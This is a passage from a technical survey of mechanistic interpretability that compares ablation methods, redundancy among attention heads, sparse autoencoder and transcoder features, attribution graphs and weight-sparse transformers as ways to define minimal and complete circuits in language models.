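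Conmy and colleagues had used this network to compare three automated search methods, all of which use resampling or an approximation of it. But they scored the methods against the circuit required under zero ablation, so every method scored lower for leaving out an edge that is unnecessary under resampling. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the resampling circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly, both in this network and in a second compiled network that reverses its input.

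So even when the program is fully known, the correct circuit depends on whether the analyst counts working out positions as part of the task. Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to IOI. Zero ablation is suitable if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only how the model picks between the names.

### Recent comparisons of ablation methods

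Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the choice of replacement can make a large difference in trained models, but not always in the same direction. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the share of predictions that stayed the same when only the circuit was kept varied by 30 percentage points depending on the replacement. Zero ablation, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero, gave the most favourable result. It also removes components that lower the right answer's logit, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

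Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite in their copying task. In the three larger models, circuits that worked well under resampling were at most 0.5% accurate when all edges outside the circuit were set to zero. Under mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the five models. They had selected the circuits by resampling, which probably discarded edges that carry necessary constants, as in X-Proportion. In their comparison of word frequencies, circuits had a small advantage on their own frequency band, which was statistically reliable in all five models under resampling but in none under mean ablation.

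A good score can also come from the wrong components. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, tested a comparison set of heads as well as the proposed circuit. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the comparison set and setting all other heads to zero gave the best accuracy on several languages. Yet ablating the comparison set did much less harm than ablating the circuit. The paper suggests that redundancy or the removal of heads that interfere with the task could explain these results.

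In some models, the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much the two methods reduced performance on different grammatical tasks when applied to the same units. The correlation was at least 0.988 in most of the models, whose mean activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero. Much of what researchers know about circuits comes from GPT-2, where the two methods give unusually different results.

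*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes optimal ablation, which replaces a removed component with the constant that minimises the model's loss, rather than with a value from a particular prompt or a plain average. This avoids much of the disruption caused by an arbitrary value, but because the constant helps the model, it may also make the removed component look less important.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the usual replacements on a single scale. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, replacing it with the value v amounts to a dose of

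λ = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = (a + a′) / 2 and Δ = a′ − a.

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces the activation with its value for the opposite statement.

Suppose the activation is 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, and let λ measure the activation on a linear scale where these values are 1 and −1. Setting the activation to zero for the true statement gives λ = −2, which is past its value for the false statement. If the two activations had been 3 and −3, the same ablation would have given λ = 0 and removed only the distinction between the statements. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can therefore each have different effects on different prompts, and averaging over prompts combines interventions of different strengths.

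### Two components joined as AND, OR or a sum

Redundancy can hide a component even when the analyst has fixed which parts may be removed and what replaces them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which two senders, A1 and A2, can affect a receiver, which it calls AND, OR and ADDER gates. The ADDER gate is a plain sum.

| A1 | A2 | AND | OR | Sum |
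|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| On | Off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test the senders by noising, an analyst starts with a clean run, in which both are on, and damages one at a time. The analyst can also use denoising, which means restoring one sender at a time in a corrupted run, where both are initially off.

| Gate | Senders that noising finds | Senders that denoising finds |
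|---|---|---|
| AND | Both | Neither |
| OR | Neither | Both |
| Sum | Both | Both |

These results hold when each sender is tested alone. A greedy search such as ACDC does slightly better because it keeps earlier removals in place. With an OR gate, it removes whichever sender it tries first and keeps the other. Mask learning also keeps one of the two, since removing both would make the circuit unfaithful and keeping both would include an unnecessary edge.

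Attribution methods can miss both heads in an OR gate. Chen and colleagues built a toy transformer in which each active head adds 1 to a total x, and the gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. With both heads on, x is 2 and the output is 1. Slightly lowering either head's contribution doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0 for both heads.

Minimality and completeness can require different senders. A minimal faithful circuit needs both senders of an AND gate but only one sender of an OR gate. Complement completeness requires only one sender of an AND gate, because removing one is enough to disable the gate, but it requires both senders of an OR gate, because disabling that gate means removing both. Both properties require every sender of a sum.

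This rule holds only when the gate's output directly determines the behaviour. In the earlier model that needs A and either B1 or B2, the OR gate feeds into an AND gate, so {A, B1} has perfect complement completeness even though it omits B2.

### Testing from both ends

Chen and colleagues modified three search methods to combine noising and denoising, which roughly doubled the computation required. They measured the complement completeness of the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small on IOI, the later-year task and grammatical agreement. The table gives the remaining IOI accuracy after they ablated circuits of 1,000 edges, so lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

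| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| Attribution | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Mask learning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Attribution gained the most, as expected, because it cannot find OR gates by noising. With 5,000 edges, the combined test reduced the remaining accuracy from 29% to 9%. Denoising alone achieved most of the improvement in completeness, but its circuits were less faithful. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising, and more faithful with attribution.

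The combined test also made results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues produced 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined test reduced this number by about 90 with mask learning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with attribution. Some of the variation between runs therefore seems to come from arbitrary choices among redundant edges.

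To identify the gates, they labelled edges found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as sums. They then ablated edges leading to the same receiver. Removing one edge of an AND pair cut the receiver's effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, from 0.50 to at most 0.04. For an OR pair, the effect fell only from 0.28 to 0.27, and for a sum it roughly halved. These results closely match the truth table, although the labels already depended on how edges respond to single changes.

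The gates were also consistent with the known IOI circuit. OR gates mostly joined heads from the same group, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND gates tended to join heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needed input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads.

The labels depend on the two searches returning similar numbers of edges. If noising returns many more, some edges that belong to sums will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot identify XOR gates. Changing either sender of an XOR gate changes its output from both starting points, so both tests would find both senders and the gate would look like a sum.

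### Backup heads

Niels and Iván describe a form of redundancy in which one component is normally idle. Node A does half of a task, and either B1 or B2 can do the other half. B1 normally suppresses B2, which takes over only if B1 is ablated. The circuit {A, B1} scores 1, like the full model. Ablating B1 in both lowers the circuit's score to 0.5 but leaves the model's at 1.

| Circuit | Faithful? | Locally minimal? | Knockout-complete? |
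|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, B2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, B1, B2 | Yes | No | Yes |

No circuit has all three properties. Knockout completeness requires the backup, but local minimality rules it out because either B1 or B2 can be removed without loss. The full circuit passes Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which avoids the conflict by allowing other nodes to be ablated first.

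Backups are hard to find because tests of the intact model may not reveal them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly idle backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. Its method therefore measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows.

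The interaction between two components is the damage from ablating both minus the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. In the truth table above, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for OR, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for AND and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for a sum. Gong and colleagues show that the change in a head's effect on the logits includes all its interactions with the removed set, even those that involve several heads at once, so there is no need to test every combination.

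One study removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and tried to recover the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had listed. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but gave only 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

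They then checked whether the backups cause the recovery. After removing the name movers, they held the backups at their normal outputs to stop them compensating, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups also lowered a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. This measure compares how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers, so it tests knockout completeness for only one choice of the set K.

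Some of the apparent recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales the remaining contributions after an ablation. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation scale, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the ranking improved from 94% to 98%.

### Are the backups really idle?

The backup heads in GPT-2 small have some effect even when the name movers are intact. Gong and colleagues found that these heads together add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers are removed. Their contribution rises gradually as more name movers are removed.

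Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require backups to switch on. In their true-or-false task, they varied the dose λ on the neurons most responsible for the answer and measured the contribution of later parts of the network. Within the normal range of activations, it approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The term "own" does not depend on the dose, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the component works against the main signal, and its contribution rises as that signal is removed. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. On this account, the apparent repair is an existing opposing effect getting weaker.

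Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at other doses fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Wang and colleagues had seen a related effect after removing the name movers. The negative name movers then opposed the right answer less, and one began to support it.

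A gradual response is evidence against a simple switch, but three of the ten IOI heads did not fit this pattern, and most of the evidence comes from one task. A negative slope does not mean that a head's total contribution is negative, because a backup can add a little to the right answer in the intact model and have a larger effect when the main signal disappears.

### Does an idle backup belong in the circuit?

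Niels and Iván think one can argue for or against including backups. An analyst who wants to explain how the model answers ordinary prompts has good reason to leave out B2, which contributes nothing in a normal run and becomes active only in a state the analyst created. Including every possible substitute could also make circuits very large, since the backups may have backups of their own. There is also no natural place to stop. Wang and colleagues arbitrarily chose the eight heads with a direct effect above 2%, and found that the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

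The case for including B2 is that a circuit should predict what happens when someone changes the model, and {A, B1} wrongly predicts that ablating B1 will halve the score. This matters most to anyone who wants to stop a behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested this on a data set of harmful responses, where their model's accuracy was 93%. Accuracy fell to 29% when they ablated the circuit found by attribution alone, to 31% with the circuit found by mask learning alone, and to 13% with the circuit found by their combined method.

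Both arguments are sound, but they support different claims. {A, B1} can be a complete account of what runs on ordinary prompts but not of what could produce the behaviour after an ablation. The case for excluding backups is weaker for real heads than in the toy model, because the documented backup heads already contribute something before any intervention.

The analyst can also hide the question by merging B1 and B2 into a single node, B. The circuit {A, B} is faithful, locally minimal and knockout-complete, because ablating B removes both the backup and the component it replaces. Much the same would happen in GPT-2 small if each node were a whole attention layer. The three name movers and six of the eight backups are in the tenth and eleventh layers, so only the two backups in the last layer would be in a node without name movers.

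## Neurons, learned features and replacement models as nodes

Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are parts of the network that an analyst is trying to explain. Many researchers now build circuits from learned features instead, which are units that a separately trained model extracts from the network's activations. Whether such a circuit counts as minimal or complete depends on that model and on how the analyst handles the activity it doesn't capture.

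### Where learned features come from

A head or an MLP block usually contributes to many unrelated behaviours, so a circuit of such components shows where a computation happens but little about what it is. Neurons are smaller, but many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If that is right, a graph of neurons has no single node for most concepts.

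A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of features. It computes a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

f = g(W(x − b) + c),

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Here g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, d_i is the direction that feature i adds, and training determines W, b and c. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary and label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

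An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses transcoders, which take the input of an MLP block and predict its output, so their features stand in for the block's neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders. Each of their features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

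### The error node

None of these models reconstructs activations perfectly. Researchers usually put the difference between the true activation and its reconstruction into an error node, so that the features and the error add up exactly to the original activation. An error node counts as one node, even though it can have thousands of dimensions and has no label.

The treatment of the error term affects which circuits qualify. Suppose a circuit needs a faithfulness score of at least 0.9. Features F1, F2 and F3 contribute 2, 1.2 and 0.3 to a logit difference of 4, and the error contributes 0.5.

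| Treatment of the error | Smallest faithful circuit | Faithfulness | Complement completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable, and a circuit may include it | F1, F2 and the error | 3.7 / 4 = 0.93 | 0.3 / 4 = 0.08 |
| Always ablated | None (all three features reach 3.5 / 4 = 0.88) | – | – |
| Always on | F1 and F2 | 3.2 / 3.5 = 0.91 | 0.3 / 3.5 = 0.09 |

F1 and F2 score well on both measures when the error is always on, but their faithfulness would be only 3.2 / 4 = 0.8 if the error were ablated. Freezing the error makes the circuit smaller without increasing how much the features explain.

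Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and tested them on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, roughly 100 features explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The circuits that Marks and colleagues went on to interpret were smaller and had a faithfulness of 0.21. The researchers measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, so none of these scores cover the earliest layers.

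They also considered it unfair to compare neurons with circuits that contain error nodes, so they plotted faithfulness again without those nodes. *RelP* (2025), which introduced an attribution method of the same name, repeats this check. Removing the error nodes for MLP blocks and attention layers did limited harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted performance. This difference is expected, since an error in an MLP block's output affects only what that block adds, whereas an error in the residual stream affects everything that earlier layers have passed on.

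*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that these errors often carry a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially on complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts. A circuit of features that is nearly complete on simple templates may therefore be much less complete on unusual text.

### Choosing the right neurons

A graph of neurons needs no error nodes, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the output of the MLP block. The main argument against using neurons was that neuron circuits were far too large. Arora and colleagues found that much of the excess size came from how earlier researchers had defined a neuron.

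The neurons' activations are the values inside an MLP block just before its final matrix multiplication. Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the block's output as the neurons instead. But the block's nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages the network to align meaningful quantities with individual activations. There is no such pressure on the output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, each block has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. A single active neuron can change all 4,096, so a circuit built from output coordinates may need thousands of nodes to represent that neuron.

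Arora and colleagues compared types of node on the same agreement tasks. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They scored nodes on 300 pairs of sentences, each pair having one singular and one plural subject. They took the highest-scoring nodes as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs, mean-ablating every node outside it. Circuits of autoencoder features could include error nodes if these scored highly enough.

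They first scored nodes with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between a node's values on the two sentences. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Both used the same attribution method, so the difference comes from changing the basis (the set of units that serve as nodes). Circuits of activations were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

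Changing the attribution method to RelP closed the remaining gap. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the difference between a node's values on the two sentences by a gradient. But it calculates the gradient in a replacement model with frozen attention patterns and normalisation scales, and with a linear approximation of the nonlinear function in each MLP block. RelP needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten. It produced the circuits mentioned earlier, which have about 200 neurons and nearly perfect scores. RelP helped only slightly with autoencoder features of MLP outputs, and didn't help with those of the residual stream.

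RelP's advantage extends beyond neurons. On the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, where nodes are whole heads and MLP blocks, its circuits for Llama 3.1 differed from perfect faithfulness by an average of 0.08 across circuit sizes, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients. Ordinary attribution patching also averaged 0.08.

RelP uses its replacement model only to help choose the nodes. Arora and colleagues tested the finished circuits in the original model, so a poor approximation could lead them to select the wrong neurons but could not make a bad circuit look faithful. The scores still leave attention unexplained, because only MLP neurons could be removed in this graph.

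Activations also had an advantage over outputs in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, with zero ablation, and when the researchers chose nodes without paired sentences. But these circuits are small only in their number of nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 high-scoring neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched groups Ameisen's team had found with cross-layer transcoders in another model. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of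 other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. The researchers did not test whether the 23 neurons, which they chose for their descriptions, form a complete circuit.

### Transcoder features that are really neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked what transcoders add to the network's own neurons. They kept only the most active neurons at each token, typically about 50 per layer, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. This makes the original MLP block a kind of transcoder that needs no dictionary.

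The pruned neurons at first did worse than transcoders at reconstructing the block's output and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct the pruned output. This brought the KL divergence from the original predictions below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error remained much higher. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour, so a large reconstruction error does not necessarily show that something important is missing.

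They next compared the weights of transcoder features with those of individual neurons, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of the same neuron. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model, neuron features made up 6% of the dictionary but 58% of all feature activations. In the largest, they made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of activations. For all but one of the transcoders, neuron features also made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes in the resulting circuits.

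Neuron features also account for most of the resemblance between a transcoder and the block it replaces. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the two respond to small changes in input, using a scale where 1 means that the responses have the same pattern. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

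This evidence mostly concerns transcoders for single layers of ordinary, non-modular models. Preliminary results for two cross-layer transcoders are consistent with it, since features that wrote more to later layers were less like any neuron.

### How attribution graphs work

Arora's team ran their tests on the original model, whereas the nodes and edges of an attribution graph describe a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues made attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

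The researchers first replaced all the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and let everything else run as usual. In the 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong. It also excluded those on which the original was at least 80% confident, which left fairly hard prompts.

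A local replacement model, built for each prompt, has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original model on that prompt. It keeps the original's attention patterns and normalisation scales, and adds each reconstruction error as a constant. The match would be exact even with an empty dictionary, because the errors would then contain everything the MLP blocks produced.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the output logits. Because attention and normalisation are fixed, the input to a feature t is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

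h_t = Σ a_s w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of node s and w_{s→t} is the weight from s to t. An embedding or error node contributes its whole vector instead of an activation times a weight. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path that an analyst traces back to an error node stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length is

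B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I.

They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges between those nodes responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, and the size of the graph depends heavily on them, as one prompt about an acronym shows.

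| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

None of these graphs is minimal in any of the senses defined earlier. The pruning ranks nodes by influence but never tests whether the output stays the same when a particular node is removed.

### What the two scores measure

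*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores that Ameisen and colleagues use. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings rather than errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from embeddings to output that travels entirely through features.

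Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from feature F and 20% from an error, and F gets 75% from an embedding and 25% from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. For the completeness score, the output has weight 1 and F has weight 0.8, which gives

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.78.

The replacement score is lower because a path counts only if it avoids errors at every step, so longer paths lose more influence. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features, a two-step path retains 64% of the influence and a four-step path retains 41%.

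This helps to explain why graphs built with cross-layer and per-layer transcoders score differently. For one prompt, the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the graph built with per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. A cross-layer feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers, which shortens paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

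The scores also depend on the prompt and on what the analyst selects. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, both scores rose with the length of the conversation, for reasons that remain unclear. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, the scores for a selected subgraph count only the features the analyst has grouped. The same graph can therefore score lower just because the analyst has grouped fewer features.

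Neither score involves ablating anything, so a high completeness score is not evidence of complement completeness.

### What a complete graph can leave out

Even a graph with perfect scores would be a complete account of only the replacement model. It could still omit important parts of the original model's computation.

Frozen attention is the clearest case. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an induction head attends to the earlier "Sally", which also followed "Aunt". The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended there. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to features for the right option, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.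 In both cases the missing step does not lower the scores, because they are calculated with the attention pattern held fixed.

The graph also includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. The suppressed features matter to the answer, but the graph omits them by default.

Error nodes can also prevent researchers from tracing a circuit. When researchers gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had caused the refusal. The completeness score at least makes this problem detectable, because error nodes lower it.

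Finally, the original model and the replacement model can compute the same activations in different ways. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders show a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduces the chain to features in layer 1. If the original model amplifies the signal step by step, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents the mechanism.

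*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that an attribution graph explains the replacement model first, and explains the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it. Matching outputs cannot show that the replacement is faithful, because two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

### Testing the graph on the original model

The best check is to change a feature's contribution in the original model and compare the result with the graph's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues did this on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature. This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the original model, but many of their edges could still be wrong.

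Other results were weaker. When the same change was made in the original model and the local replacement model, their responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. Changing the model's output also often required pushing features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero was not enough. Part of the mechanism must therefore lie outside the changed features.

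Some of the agreement is also automatic. When attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost entirely from how the researchers calculate the edge, so only effects that pass through further features provide a real test.

Frozen errors are also a problem here, because an intervention can change the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) isolates this effect by supplying the exact feature activations after an intervention. These still left a mean error of 0.269 when combined with the error from before the intervention, but reproduced the change almost perfectly when combined with the updated error. An analyst could therefore predict every feature correctly and still get the model's response wrong.

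The diagrams most readers see leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand and deliberately omit some that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. They did not measure how much of the behaviour these simplified diagrams explain.

### Different dictionaries, different nodes

Two analysts studying the same layer of the same model can also get different nodes because they trained different dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random initialization within each pair. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one that read from and wrote to nearly the same directions.

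| Features in dictionary | Shared features | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. The final number is close to 20,480, the total if each of the layer's neurons counts as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. At most dictionary sizes, more than half of the shared features were neuron features.

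Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Individual features covered fewer prompts as the dictionary grew. A circuit for saying "during" might therefore need one node with a small dictionary and several with a large one.

Splitting a head into its neurons refines the graph, but using a larger dictionary generally does not, because its features are not parts of the smaller dictionary's features and the two dictionaries leave different errors. A circuit that is subset-minimal in one dictionary's graph may therefore have no counterpart in the other's.

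The number of nodes can still stay about the same. Arora and colleagues compared autoencoders with 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and found no significant difference in how small the circuits could be. Two analysts could therefore find circuits of the same size that contain different features.

A better score also doesn't guarantee a better account of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had higher completeness and replacement scores but, if anything, responded to interventions slightly less like the original model did.

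### Neurons or learned features?

The main argument for learned features is what they allow people to understand. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to 0% for the best neuron. In another example, three neurons with mixed meanings were active on the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder combined neurons into features specific to the colour. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they were harder to interpret across their full range of activations.

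Features can also suggest hypotheses that hold up when tested in the original model. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" before "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the model produced the article. Ablating such planning features made the model less likely to choose "an" on prompts of this kind. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features' activations by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying those of random features did not. These experiments support the proposed mechanism but do not show that the graph is complete.

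Neurons have the advantage of being part of the network, so they leave no reconstruction error and are the same for every analyst who studies the model. They also need no extra training, whereas Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons performed worse than transcoders on all their measures. But they kept only neurons above an activation threshold, and Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen's team never applied its own gradient-based tracing to ordinary neurons. The later results suggest that the threshold and the attribution method explain much of the difference.

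Neurons are the safer choice for claims about minimality and completeness, because an analyst can ablate exactly what the circuit leaves out and there is no unlabelled remainder. Learned features are more useful for explaining what a circuit does, provided that someone then tests the explanation in the original model. An analyst can also combine the two, for example by finding the circuit in neurons and using features to interpret them.

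### Training a network to have simpler circuits

A more radical approach is to train a network whose parts are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only one in four activations at each node location.

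In an ordinary transformer, every neuron connects to every coordinate of the residual stream, so an analyst must decide which connections are too weak to matter. In a weight-sparse transformer, most of these connections do not exist. Gao and colleagues could therefore use a very fine graph, whose nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of single residual coordinates, and whose edges are non-zero weights. Rotating the residual stream's coordinates would generally destroy this sparsity, so training gives the network a preferred set of coordinates that an ordinary residual stream lacks.

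The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance with all other nodes mean-ablated. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Ablating only the circuits severely damaged performance, which is evidence of complement completeness as well as faithfulness.

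The simplest circuit determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects its type. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, out of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the network.

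Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good faithfulness score on the prompts used to find it.

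Even here, the network does not fully determine the circuit. The automatic search left some unnecessary nodes, which the researchers removed by hand. In a few cases they also merged nodes that seemed redundant and rescaled the result, although they warn that merging can hide superposition. They consider mean ablation an imperfect test of faithfulness. Circuits for harder tasks still contain nodes with several roles, and the components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

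Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and do not expect them ever to match the most capable models.

To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with the colon that ends a line such as "while True:" had a weaker effect. When bridges are used, the sparse model is a replacement model, so a circuit that is minimal in it may not be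 minimal in the ordinary model. Only a few interventions provide evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

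## Graphs that compute the same function

Two graphs can describe the same layer of a network, and always give the same output, without either being a refinement of the other. A rotation is the simplest example. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, h1 and h2, and a later component outputs y = h1. The circuit for y then needs only the node h1. But an analyst can also describe the layer with the coordinates

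u = (h1 + h2) / √2 and v = (h1 − h2) / √2.

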